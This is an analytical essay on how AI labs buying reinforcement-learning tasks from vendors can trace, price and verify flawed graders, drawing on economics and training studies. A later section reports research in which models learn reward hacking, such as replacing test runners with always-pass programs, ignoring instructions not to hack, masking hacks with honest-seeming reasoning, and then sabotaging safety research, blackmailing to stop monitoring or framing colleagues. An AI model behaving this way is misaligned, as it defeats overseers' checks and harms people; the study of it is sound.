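A lab that finds a mistake in its training recipe will probably stop looking for other causes, since it has a good explanation. But the chance that the batch of tasks is also flawed is still higher than it was before the run.

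The lab can also seem to confirm a wrong diagnosis. Suppose the recipe was fine and a flawed batch spoiled the run. The lab changes the learning rate from one sensible value to another and tries again. The batch spoils only half of all runs, so the new run has a 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5% chance of coming out clean, even though the change did nothing to fix the problem.

Unlike in the example, the two flaws in Deng and colleagues' experiments were not independent, because the recipe influenced whether the loophole showed at all. This makes attribution even harder, since there may be no answer to which of the two was responsible.

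### When both sides affect the result

Economists have studied this kind of problem outside AI. Bengt Holmström's "Moral Hazard in Teams" (1982) considers people who produce something together when nobody can observe each member's effort, so pay can depend only on the joint result. Holmström showed that if the members share the whole result among themselves, no way of dividing it gives all of them a full incentive to work.

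Suppose a spoiled run costs $1 million. The lab and the vendor can each take a precaution that costs $60,000 and cuts the risk by ten percentage points, which saves $100,000 on average, so both precautions are worth taking. But if the two agree to split any loss equally, each gains only $50,000 from its own precaution, less than it costs, so neither takes it. If the vendor bears the whole loss, it will check its graders properly, but the lab will lose no money by being careless with the learning rate.

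The vendor and the lab will both take care only if each stands to lose at least $600,000, which adds up to more than the total loss. Holmström's solution is to bring in an outsider who takes the difference. The vendor would pay a penalty of $600,000, of which the lab would receive $400,000 and the outsider would keep $200,000. But after a bad run, the vendor and the lab would both prefer to settle privately and share that $200,000. In many businesses the customer or the owner can act as the outsider, but an AI lab can't easily do so because its own training recipe affects the result.

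Russell Cooper and Thomas Ross studied a buyer and a seller in this position in "Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard" (1985). The seller decides how well to make the product, the buyer decides how carefully to use it, and neither can observe the other's choice. A full warranty would make the buyer careless and no warranty would make the seller careless, so the best available warranty covers part of the loss, and both sides still take too little care. In the case of the busy sales database, the lab has no reason to limit the load if the vendor has to pay for every failure, and the vendor has little reason to make the software robust if it never has to pay.

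Better attribution would ease the problem, because a warranty could then depend on proof of fault. Labs can look for this proof in several ways, which differ greatly in cost and reliability.

### Tracing behaviour back to training data

Data attribution methods estimate how much each piece of training data contributed to a model's behavior. Many of them compare gradients, which describe how training on a piece of data would change the model's weights. If an attempt's gradient points in the same direction as the change that would make the model show a certain bad behavior, the attempt may have contributed to that behavior.

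Nautiyal tested several of these methods on a habit with a known cause. He first used ten examples to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT", and then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the attempts earned a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT". The task was to identify the attempts that had received the bonus.

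About 40% of the attempts the methods picked were correct, compared with 9% for random choice. But Nautiyal got nearly the same result by ranking the training steps by gradient size, without reference to "QZXBT". In two of three runs, this crude ranking matched or beat the best method. The methods had mostly found the steps in which the model learned something. Under GRPO, only groups with differing rewards change the model, and the bonus had created such differences where there might have been none. Steps with a bonus therefore had larger gradients, whatever the bonus was for.

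Good tasks of medium difficulty also produce differences in reward and large gradients, so a lab that relied on such a method might blame the vendor whose tasks had taught the model most.

Nautiyal then compared single attempts from the same group, after correcting for their fluency. The three runs had identical settings but different random seeds. In the table, 50% is the chance level.

| Run | Attempts told apart by gradient direction | Attempts told apart by gradient size | Test prompts that triggered the habit |
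|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 73% | 100% |
| 2 | 62% | 52% | 40% |
| 3 | 63% | 74% | 70% |

Direction is the measure that should reveal the cause, but it worked in some runs and not in others. The result also changed within a run. When Nautiyal drew a fresh set of attempts from the model in run 2, the 62% fell to 53%, which was no longer clearly better than guessing. A lab with a single run could have reached either conclusion, with no way of knowing that the other was just as likely.

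The one consistent sign of success came when Nautiyal looked only at the part of an attempt that contained "QZXBT". That part's gradient pointed in the expected direction in all three runs. Attribution may therefore work better on short passages than on whole attempts, at least for a habit as easy to locate as a single odd word.

Other researchers report more encouraging results, though mostly for a different purpose. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, were the first to adapt data attribution to training in which the model's own behaviour determines what data it sees next. They scored each training round's records separately, and learning improved when they removed the most harmful ones. Many of these had misleading advantages, with a poor action marked as better than average or a good one as worse. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*,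 discarded attempts whose gradients pointed away from those of solutions people preferred. Across five language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this method did significantly better than standard training in 36 of 45 comparisons.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, followed the effects of data over several rounds. They found that when a program was learning to land a simulated spacecraft, a record could look harmful at first and prove useful later. On six standard control problems, filtering data by the paper's scores cut the number of attempts needed for the same performance by 43% on average. On two problems, they also compared the scores with the results of removing data and retraining, and found a correlation of about 0.2, where 1 is perfect.

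A method can be useful for filtering data and still be weak evidence in a dispute. A filter only has to be right somewhat more often than chance, because its mistakes average out over thousands of decisions, while a lab that wants a refund has to be right about one vendor.

Attribution is much more accurate when the training data don't change during training. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, planted a small number of harmful or sabotaged examples in a dataset for supervised fine-tuning. When they traced the resulting behaviour in three models, at least 99% of the ten highest-ranked examples were planted. The planted examples closely resembled the behaviour they caused, which must have helped. A grader that rewards wrong answers may not leave examples that resemble the behaviour it causes.

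Using attribution scores to decide who pays is also difficult because the lab controls the model. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) studied a proposal to pay authors according to how much their books influence a model's output. They trained a small model on 20 books, 15 of them by authors entitled to payment, then trained it further on those 15 and made it partly forget the other five. Under one widely used attribution method, the entitled authors' share of each dollar fell from 72 cents to 26, and under another it fell to 60. A judging model recognised these authors' styles more often than before, although the trained model predicted their text less accurately.

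Both steps have ordinary technical uses, so a developer could take them without meaning to affect anyone's payment. The experiment was about books, but a vendor of training tasks would have the same reason to distrust a score that depends on what the lab did to the model afterwards.

### Removing a vendor's tasks and training again

The more direct approach is to remove the suspect data, retrain and see whether the fault disappears. Nautiyal did this in an earlier version of the "QZXBT" experiment, in which the bonus continued throughout training. In three runs, removing the attempts that had received the bonus lowered the share of test prompts that triggered the habit by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Removing the same number of other attempts made no difference in any run. Some of the habit remained because the ten initial examples had also taught it.

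Unlike Nautiyal, a lab doesn't know which attempts to remove, but it knows which vendor supplied each task, so it can remove one vendor's tasks at a time.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traced a real fault to its source in a similar way. The open model OLMo 3 had become more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected, with the rate rising from 12% to 32% during a stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers. Blank and colleagues repeated this stage with each of the two main sources of pairs alone. One source produced less than half of the original increase. The other, in which a large model had written all the better answers and a small model all the worse ones, produced a slightly larger increase than the original. When they swapped the labels in that source, so that the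 small model's answers counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%.

They couldn't trace the fault to particular examples within the source. The data contained no examples of a model giving in to a user who was wrong. Removing up to 60,000 pairs chosen by an attribution method had little effect, even though the method had worked on other unwanted behaviours. The fault seems to have come from pairs throughout the source, each contributing a little.

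These were pairs of answers rather than tasks with graders, but a purchased batch of tasks could conceivably have the same kind of fault. The lab would then know which vendor was responsible but couldn't identify any individual bad task, and the vendor could truthfully say that every task had passed inspection.

Retraining also takes many runs, because one per vendor isn't enough. With the figures from the earlier example and a sound recipe, a run that still includes the flawed batch comes out clean 47.5% of the time, so one clean run without vendor A's tasks is weak evidence that vendor A supplied the batch. If the lab does five runs without each vendor, the chance that all five come out clean while the flawed batch is still in the mix is about 2% (0.475^5 ≈ 0.024). Testing ten vendors this way takes 50 runs, and there is still about a 20% chance that at least one of the nine vendors that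 didn't supply the flawed batch will appear responsible.

This investigation is affordable for a small model. Deng and colleagues' runs on their 4-billion-parameter model took about 49 GPU-hours each, so 50 of them would cost around $5,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. If each run costs $1 million, 50 runs cost $50 million. Most vendors charge six or seven figures a quarter, so the lab would spend far more on finding the cause than it could hope to recover.

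Other designs need less compute. The lab could leave out half of the vendors and then divide the suspect half again, which would take about four rounds, or 20 runs, for ten vendors. This works only if exactly one vendor is at fault. The lab could also restart from a copy of the model saved shortly before the trouble began, if the damage hadn't already started by then. Or it could repeat the experiment on a smaller model. Deng and colleagues' simulator learned from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and ranked recipes for the larger one well, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual onsets. But both models could exploit that loophole, and an experiment on a small model would miss a loophole that only a strong one can find.

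Removing tasks also changes the length of the run and the order of the remaining tasks, and order alone can delay hacking considerably. A careful lab would replace the removed tasks with similar ones. It could also check, as Nautiyal did, that removing a random set of the same size has no effect.

### Reading the attempts

All this may be unnecessary if someone reads what the model did. In *You never spend time with your model and we can ALL tell*, Auriel W argues that people who spend time with a model's attempts learn to sort the bad ones into failures of the model and failures of the environment. If the environment fails in more than 5% of cases, she advises fixing it before doing anything else. The threshold is a rule of thumb, but it comes from long practice, as she writes that she has looked through thousands of attempts.

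Her examples show why this can work so well. In one environment, when a call to another program times out, the software returns a default value instead of an error, so the model learns that such calls always succeed. In another, a customer-support agent is rewarded when a ticket's status changes to "resolved", so it learns to change the status without solving the customer's problem. Anyone who reads these attempts can see what went wrong, and a different learning rate wouldn't explain it. The record also shows which task the attempt belongs to, so the lab knows which vendor to contact.

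Reading attempts can greatly change the odds that a batch is flawed. Suppose it reveals a serious flaw in 80% of batches that have one and raises a false alarm in 5% of those that don't. The chance of a flawed batch, which was 26% after a spoiled run, rises to 85% if readers find a flaw and drops to 7% if they don't. The reading takes a few days of work instead of 50 training runs. Zarov and colleagues' audits support the view that labs can trace many faults by reading attempts.

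The 5% may be far too low. More than half of the public tasks that Zhang and colleagues judged had a test that rejects correct work, so a determined reader will find something wrong in almost any large batch. If readers found an apparently serious flaw in half of the harmless batches too, finding one would raise the chance only from 26% to 36%. Showing that a task has a flaw is much easier than showing that the flaw spoiled the run. Purchased tasks may contain fewer flaws, which would make finding one stronger evidence.

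Reading attempts also works less well when each one looks harmless by itself. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and a check of its verbal habits showed that it was using the word "goblin" 175% more often. A single "goblin" in an answer seemed harmless, and the company didn't investigate further.

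Some months later, ChatGPT was mentioning creatures more often. OpenAI noticed that a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Its researchers then compared training attempts at the same task with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to attempts with those words in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. The habit had also spread to answers without that personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's answers as training examples.

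Comparing attempts eventually settled the question, and OpenAI removed the reward. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it ended up with the same tendency to mention goblins. OpenAI had designed the reward itself and had all the records, so it had no vendor to persuade.

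## Flaws that nobody ever traces

OpenAI traced its goblins because users and employees kept running into them. It writes that the problem crept in without a falling test score or a spike in a training metric, so a duller habit might still be there.

The fourth premise is that some flaws are never traced to the task that caused them, so the lab keeps using its model without learning that it bought a faulty task.

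Nobody can count untraced flaws in real training runs. The evidence comes from researchers who trained the same model on better and worse tasks and compared the results, which a buyer with only one trained model can't do. They used public tasks or built their own, so the effects may differ in size for purchased tasks.

### How a flaw stays hidden

Some flawed tasks only waste computation, because no attempt ever passes. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a grader rejects every answer in a whole domain, the model gets no useful signal there, however long it trains. The lab will probably conclude that the tasks are too hard.

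An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests how much this can slow a run. They trained a small model on 7,500 tasks that had passed their audit and, separately, on 7,500 that had passed the usual execution check but failed the audit. After 250 steps, the model had mastered 35.3% of the good tasks in the first run and 23.8% of the rejected tasks in the second, where mastering a task means solving it on all eight attempts. Liu and colleagues think the second run kept using attempts on tasks that the model could probably never master. Mechanize estimates that computing costs $2,400 per task, so 50 dead tasks would cost a lab $120,000, and the only sign of them would be slightly slower progress.

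Other flaws do make the model worse, but by less than the results vary from run to run. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), repeated coding runs had a standard deviation of about half a point or less for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1 point for a 7-billion-parameter model. Most of the standard deviations in *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which used a 4-billion-parameter model, were between one and three points, and one on code reached 6.9. Published error bars usually cover only the randomness in testing a finished model, but *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variation between training runs was about twice as large.

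A lab can overcome this noise only by repeating runs. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ is the number of points a flaw costs, the lab needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs with each of two batches to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of one point, a flaw that costs 2.5 points, about the benefit of auditing the SWE-Gym tasks, takes three or four runs per batch. A flaw that costs half a point takes 64. Small comparisons can easily mislead. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two ways of rewarding a model, with three runs each, and found that the variation between runs was larger than the difference between the rewards.

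The hardest flaws to find don't affect the scores but change something that nobody measures. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right. It would have got full marks on any test with the coin in its usual place.

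Højmark and colleagues looked for a similar confusion in OpenAI's o3. They took versions of the model from different stages of reinforcement learning and trained each to believe that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that later versions favored what the grader rewarded more than earlier ones did, on average across 14 coding evaluations. Nobody has linked this change to faulty tasks. But an ordinary benchmark couldn't have revealed the change, because there the grader rewards what the user wants.

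Even a lab that finds a grading error may not be able to tell how the error affected the model. OpenAI discovered that its training had accidentally graded the written reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company tries to avoid this because it expects that enough of this grading would make a model's reasoning less useful for monitoring. Its analyses found no clear damage, but it couldn't rule out "effects which are harder to measure".

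### Two labs, one recipe

Imagine two labs that train the same model with the same recipe, but one has bought slightly worse tasks. Neither sees the other's results. Each tests its model before and after training, finds a clear improvement and renews its contract.

Liu and colleagues' comparison of weak and strengthened tests would be close to an example of an untraced flaw if its two runs had taken place at separate companies. The best score at the company with weak tests would be about four points below the other company's. Few buyers would complain, though, because their model would still have gained about eight points from its starting score of about 47% on SWE-bench Verified. The company's training records would even look better. By step 250, its model would appear to have mastered 40.9% of the tasks, compared with 29.0% at the other company, because the weak tests count some wrong fixes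 as successes.

Testing the final model more thoroughly wouldn't help. Its score can be written as

$$S = S_0 + G - D + \varepsilon$$

where $S_0$ is the starting score, $G$ is the gain the recipe would have produced with sound tasks, $D$ is the loss from flaws in the tasks, and $\varepsilon$ is luck. With enough test questions, the company can measure $S$ and $S_0$ almost exactly. Ignoring luck, it then knows that $G - D$ is eight points. But it can't tell whether sound tasks would also have gained eight points or would have gained twelve, because $D$ is the difference between its model and one that nobody trained.

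Thorough testing can expose particular bad habits, such as writing answers into the code, but it can't show how much improvement the lab missed. A rival's published scores help little, since the rival probably used a different starting model, training recipe and budget.

A model can improve even if the grader never checks its answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained versions of the open model OLMo-2 with random rewards and tested them on school mathematics. One version started at 20.5%, and the best of its 32 runs reached 68.5%. The training questions were also random, each a string of meaningless tokens below an instruction to solve the maths problem. When Mao and colleagues removed the instruction, no run got above 23%. They think that random rewards can sometimes bring out an ability the model already has but rarely uses.

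That was the luckiest run, and the effect depends heavily on the model. Versions from early in OLMo-2's initial training barely improved even when the researchers rewarded correct answers. In a related experiment with 16 runs per condition, the average gain from random rewards ranged from 0.6 to 13.7 points. But a lab that did only one run could get a lucky one, and would then have a much better model even though its grader gave rewards at random.

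### The same problems with weak and strong tests

The most careful measurement of how much weak tests harm a model is in Chuyifei Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026). Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main hypotheses, the number of runs and the criterion for a harmful effect before seeing any results.

Zhang's experiment used MBPP, a public collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. A later project, MBPP+, added about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 of the problems, using either the original tests or the added ones as the grader and keeping everything else the same. Each version had five runs of 400 steps with different random seeds. Zhang then repeated the experiment with small models from DeepSeek and Meta's Llama family.

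The final evaluation scored all the models on the same 292 held-out problems, using the added tests. In the Qwen family, the models trained with strong tests scored only 0.20 points higher. The upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, half of the 1.5-point loss that Zhang had set in advance as the tolerable limit. Both versions had improved on the starting model, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP problems and about 1.6 on the others, so a failure to learn doesn't explain the small gap.

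During training, however, the weak tests gave 8.37 points more reward. A lab that judged the two graders by training reward would have preferred the worse one.

Zhang examined all 2,821 attempts in the Qwen runs that passed the original tests but failed the added ones. About half (47.57%) had genuine bugs, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. Most of the others failed through no fault of the model, for example because an added test rejected correct code or used invalid inputs. The first version of this count put the share of genuine bugs at 68.84%, but closer review showed that more of the failures weren't the model's fault. A lab that treated every failure on the stricter tests as proof of a flaw would have concluded that the original tests missed about twice as many bugs as they did.

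Before training, Zhang had also tried a way to predict where the weak tests would reward wrong answers that took little compute. The untrained model wrote 16 solutions to each problem. Zhang then took the solutions that passed the original tests and calculated what share of them failed the added ones. This share predicted fairly well which problems would produce false positives in training.

| | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
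|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the audit and false positives in training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Share of rewarded attempts that were false, flagged problems minus clean ones | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Share of false positives with genuine bugs | 48% | 45% | 63% |

The Llama figure for genuine bugs had the least review. In the Qwen runs, 18 problems accounted for about half of the false positives, so a lab could remove many false positives by repairing a few sets of tests. But the audit needs a second, stronger set of tests for comparison. MBPP+ supplies one, whereas a lab that buys a task would usually have to write its own.

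According to Zhang, the many wrong rewards did so little damage because they mostly went to mistakes the models were already making before training. For 9 of the 11 recurring errors Zhang checked, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among the trained models'. False positives also didn't become noticeably more common during training, making up 14.5% of rewarded attempts in the first quarter of the Qwen runs and 15.2% in the last. Zhang found no growth over 800 steps in longer runs with the other two model families, though a rise of four points would probably have gone undetected in the Llama runs.

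The weak tests could still have done some harm. In 12% to 14% of the groups with a passing attempt, every pass was false, so GRPO reinforced only wrong programs. On the 47 examination problems whose original tests were weak, the Qwen models trained with strong tests did 1.60 points better, but the DeepSeek models trained with strong tests did 1.39 points worse. Zhang chose this comparison after seeing the data.

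The experiment provides little evidence about larger models or longer tasks. It used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and problems that take a few lines of code to solve, while a purchased task may keep a much larger model working in a repository for dozens of turns. Five runs per version are also too few to reliably detect a gap between 0.2 and 1.5 points.

### Does a flaw matter if nobody can see it?

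Zhang's result supports a reasonable objection to the credence-good view. If a flaw makes no measurable difference, the lab has lost nothing important, and a vendor that skips the extra tests is only avoiding pointless work. This may well be true of the MBPP tests, since writing a hundred more per problem would have gained a buyer less than a point.

But Zhang could rule out a large loss only by training the other set of models. A lab with only the models trained on weak tests would have seen an improvement of two or three points and had no way to tell whether it had missed another 0.2 points or another five.

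Other flaws have clearly held models back and would have been just as easy to overlook. The arithmetic model that Egashira and colleagues rewarded for writing "Certainly" still improved, but its accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained with a sound grader. A lab that used only the faulty grader would have seen its model improve and might well have been pleased with the task.

The outcomes probably differ partly because some errors were easier for the model to learn to trigger. A single word was enough to trigger the error in Egashira and colleagues' grader. In the MBPP problem with the most persistent false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so training had no single trick to reinforce. Liu and colleagues' coding tasks are closer to what labs buy, and weak tests did seem to lower the model's score by several points there, but that comparison has only one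 run on each side. Zhang's has five, on much simpler problems. Together, these studies suggest that the harm varies a great deal, and that a lab can't tell from its own model's scores how much harm it suffered.

Small losses can also add up. Suppose a lab buys tasks from ten vendors, and the flaws in each vendor's batch lower the final model's score by 0.4 points. If the losses add, the model scores four points lower than it would have without the flaws. Yet to detect any one vendor's share, the lab would need about 100 training runs with that vendor's flaws and 100 without them, assuming a standard deviation of one point between runs. Each vendor could truthfully say that no test had found a problem with its tasks.

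### When cheating on tests leads to other misbehaviour

The objection is least convincing when the harm appears where the lab isn't looking. The best-known example comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025). Anthropic researchers told models about possible reward hacks, through prompts or specially written documents, and then trained them in coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The models learned to hack and, according to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and cooperate with malicious actors. The coding tasks required none of this behaviour, and a coding benchmark wouldn't have revealed it.

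Jose and Stastny found a similar effect in an open Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and gave it hints about how to cheat, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. They also trained it in a version of the environment with the loopholes closed. The design is much like the two-lab experiment, but they measured conduct as well as scores. The models that learned to hack scored worse in simulated situations where they could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or falsely accuse a colleague of breaking the law. The models trained without loopholes showed no such change.

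The wider misbehaviour largely disappeared when the training prompt said that hacking was acceptable in this case, although the model still hacked. Jose and Stastny then tried to produce the same protection in advance by training the model on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as harmless. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of hacking, even under hostile questioning. But once it had learned to hack, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. A lab that relied on what the model said before it learned to hack would have wrongly concluded that the documents had worked.

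*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, reports less consistent results with the open models Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. Most of the models learned to hack but misbehaved only on some tests. One Olmo model framed its colleague in 65% of trials, but its average across all the tests was 12.8%. A lab might have found an alarming problem or hardly any, depending on which tests it had chosen. The paper also reports that a common training penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its starting point, made some models hack while their written reasoning described an honest attempt. This would make the flaw harder to find by reading what the model wrote.

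A further study, Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found almost no wider misbehaviour. The researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on varied coding environments without telling them about the loopholes. Both models learned to cheat, and also cheated in some unfamiliar environments. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first, and it sometimes replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. But training made no difference on the six misbehaviour tests from the Anthropic study, and nearly all scores stayed close to zero. This was true even when the models had strongly worded instructions never to hack, which they learned to ignore.

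Yudelson and Ivanov aren't sure why their results differ. The two models aren't immune to broad misalignment, since they can develop it by imitating bad examples. Training on many different hacks may have taught them a collection of tricks rather than a general disposition to misbehave. The documents used in earlier studies may also have already linked hacking with bad character, or the training may have been too short.

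These studies show that rewarding a model for cheating can change its behavior in unrelated situations, though it often doesn't. They don't show that every false positive carries this risk, because the researchers chose or built environments where models could cheat outright. The buggy programs in Zhang's experiment looked like honest attempts, and nobody has shown that rewarding such programs leads to anything worse than more bugs. A missing test for one pandas option is therefore probably much less dangerous than a grader the model can switch off.

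A lab would have to test for blackmail and false accusations to notice this kind of harm. If it found a model framing its colleagues, it would probably look first at the model's safety training, and might never check a batch of coding tasks it had bought months earlier.

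## What unverifiable quality does to prices

A lab may know roughly how common flawed tasks are without being able to tell which vendors sold them. It will then offer every vendor about the same price, based on average quality. Akerlof showed that such offers can drive good sellers out of a market and, in the worst case, stop all trade.

### Paying for the average

In Akerlof's example, used cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times as much, so if everyone could see the quality, every car could be sold at a price that benefits both sides. But buyers can't see it, so they offer one price for all cars. At a price of 1, only the owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 to a buyer, who therefore won't pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the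 owners of the best remaining cars withdraw, the average falls to 0.375, and a car is worth only about 0.56 to a buyer. At any price, the cars on offer are worth at least a quarter less to buyers than the price, so no cars are sold.

With training tasks, a bad purchase can cost the lab more than the price it paid. Suppose a sound task is worth $2,000 to a lab after it has paid for the computing, and costs a careful vendor $1,000 to build. A flawed task teaches the model nothing and wastes $2,400 of computing. If a share $g$ of the tasks on the market are sound, the most a lab should pay for one is

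$$P = 2000g - 2400(1-g)$$

If 75% of tasks are sound, the average task is worth $1,500 − $600 = $900 to a lab. Careful vendors lose $100 on every task at that price, so they leave or stop being careful. The remaining tasks are flawed, and a lab shouldn't accept them even for free. The price covers a careful vendor's costs only if more than about 77% of tasks are sound, so in this example a difference of two or three percentage points determines whether a market exists.

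The decline can also happen in stages. Suppose vendors offer 100 tasks, of which 25 are flawed. Of the sound ones, 25 cost $600 to build, 25 cost $800 and 25 cost $1,000. If the lab offers $900 per task, the vendors whose tasks cost $1,000 leave. Only 50 of the remaining 75 tasks are sound, so the lab lowers its offer to $533, and the other careful vendors, whose costs are all higher, leave too. Akerlof counts this lost business as part of the cost of dishonesty, along with the money that cheated buyers lose.

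Akerlof's car owners already have their cars and know how good they are, whereas task vendors choose how carefully to work and often don't know which of their tasks are flawed. But his more general point applies well to vendors too. When buyers judge sellers by a group average, most of the reward for good quality goes to the group. Suppose twenty vendors each sell 1,000 tasks, and one of them raises its share of sound tasks from 75% to 95%. Labs gain $880,000 from the improvement, but the market average rises by only one percentage point, which adds $44 to the price of every task. The vendor that improved its tasks earns an extra $44,000, and the other nineteen together earn an extra $836,000 without improving theirs.

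All this assumes that labs know nothing about individual tasks or vendors, which is too pessimistic. If inspection caught half of the flawed tasks and the lab paid only for tasks that passed, about 86% of those would be sound, and the lab could offer $1,371 for each. An audit like the one on SWE-Gym could plausibly catch half of the tasks whose tests reject correct work.

The market is also growing fast, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a recorded talk by Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, the host says that Mercor's annual revenue rate had gone from $1 billion to $2 billion in about four months. Buyers evidently think the average task is worth its price, which could be true even if many of the tasks they get are bad.

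Some buyers may have given up on vendors. According to tomwong001, in *The data industry is still immature*, Chinese labs have found the quality of purchased data rather poor and usually prefer to build environments themselves. We would expect this from Akerlof's argument, but the account is second-hand, and labs also build in-house for other reasons. Some Chinese labs apparently still buy from vendors, since Kourabi and Patel believe that the data firm Surge sells to Moonshot and Z.ai.

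### Does expensive computing protect quality?

The $2,400 in the example comes from Mechanize, whose founders draw nearly the opposite conclusion from it. Erdil and colleagues argue that labs with large computing bills will pay more for tasks, because it makes no sense to save a few hundred dollars on a task and then waste thousands training on it.

The estimate starts from the price of xAI's Grok 4 model, which cost $15 per million tokens of output in August 2025 (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). At that price, an attempt of 500,000 tokens would cost $7.50. With 64 attempts per task, the computing for one task would cost $480 in one training run, or $2,400 if the lab used the task five times.

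The 500,000 tokens were a forecast. Erdil and colleagues estimated that an attempt at a difficult task took about 100,000 tokens when they wrote, and expected this to grow fivefold within a year. At 100,000 tokens, the same calculation gives $480 over the life of a task, so they already thought it inefficient to pay much less than $500 for one. They predicted that within about a year, labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models.

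Mechanize sells carefully made tasks, so the conclusion is in its interest, and the estimate is open to doubt. Erdil and colleagues base it on the price of Grok 4 because xAI could have sold the same computing to customers. This is reasonable if customers would have bought it, but the price includes xAI's margin, so the direct cost of training is lower.

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an estimate that the computing for a difficult coding task costs only $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each. Mechanize's 320 attempts fall within that range, so the two estimates differ mainly in the cost per attempt. A reader objected that Redwood's figure was too low by a factor of 10 or 100, because a training run might take 100 steps of 100 attempts, or 10,000 in all. That total doesn't show that each task needs 10,000 attempts, because a run normally spreads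 its attempts over many tasks.

Foody's talk provides a rough check on Mechanize's estimate. Mercor trained GLM 4.7, an open Chinese model, on 1,800 of its tasks with about $500,000 of computing, or about $280 per task. That is a little over half of Mechanize's $480 for a single run, and five runs at Mercor's cost would come to about $1,400 per task. Mercor is also a vendor, and GLM 4.7 is probably cheaper to run than a frontier lab's flagship model, but the figure suggests that Mechanize's estimate is high but not absurd.

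The estimate strongly affects the lemons problem. If a flawed task wasted only $280 and the rest of the example stayed the same, a lab could pay $1,430 a task with 75% of tasks sound. Careful vendors could stay in business as long as about 56% of tasks were sound, instead of 77%.

Mechanize and Akerlof can both be right, because they describe different purchases. Mechanize assumes that a lab that pays more gets better tasks, but Akerlof's buyers can't count on that. Suppose the computing per task doubles from $2,400 to $4,800, and a sound task becomes worth $2,500 instead of $2,000 because the lab uses it to train a more capable model. The lab would now pay up to $2,500 for a task it knew to be sound, as Mechanize predicts. For an unproven task from a market where 75% are sound, it would pay only $675, down from $900, because a flawed task would waste twice as much computing.

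The second result depends on the numbers. If the value of a sound task had risen by more than $800, the lab would have paid more for unproven tasks as well. Either way, the difference between the two prices grows, in the example from $1,100 to $1,825. That difference is the most the lab would pay for proof that a task is sound. Expensive computing therefore gives labs a stronger reason to want good tasks and to look for ways to recognize them, but it doesn't make them easier to recognize.

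### When a high price can signal quality

A lab might take a high price as a sign of good work. Wolinsky (1983), in *Prices as Signals of Product Quality*, showed that this can be sensible. In his model, better quality costs more to produce and only the seller knows for certain what it has produced, but buyers receive some information about quality without any effort. In equilibrium, each price then corresponds to one level of quality. The price has to exceed the cost of production, by a larger margin when buyers have poorer information.

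A simplified version shows why. Suppose careful work costs a vendor $1,000 per task and careless work costs $400. The lab sees a few samples before ordering, and if the work is careless, it notices with probability $s$ and orders elsewhere. At a price $P$, a careful vendor earns $P - 1000$, while a careless one earns $P - 400$ but gets the order only with probability $1 - s$. Careful work pays better if

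$$P > 400 + \frac{600}{s}$$

If the lab has an even chance of noticing careless work, a price above $1,600 signals quality, because a vendor charging that much would lose too many orders by being careless. If the chance is one in four, the price has to be above $2,800, but the lab wouldn't pay more than $2,000 even for a task it knew to be sound, so no price can signal quality. In this example, that happens whenever the chance of noticing is below 37.5%. If the lab never notices careless work, a careless vendor earns $600 more per task than a careful one at any price.

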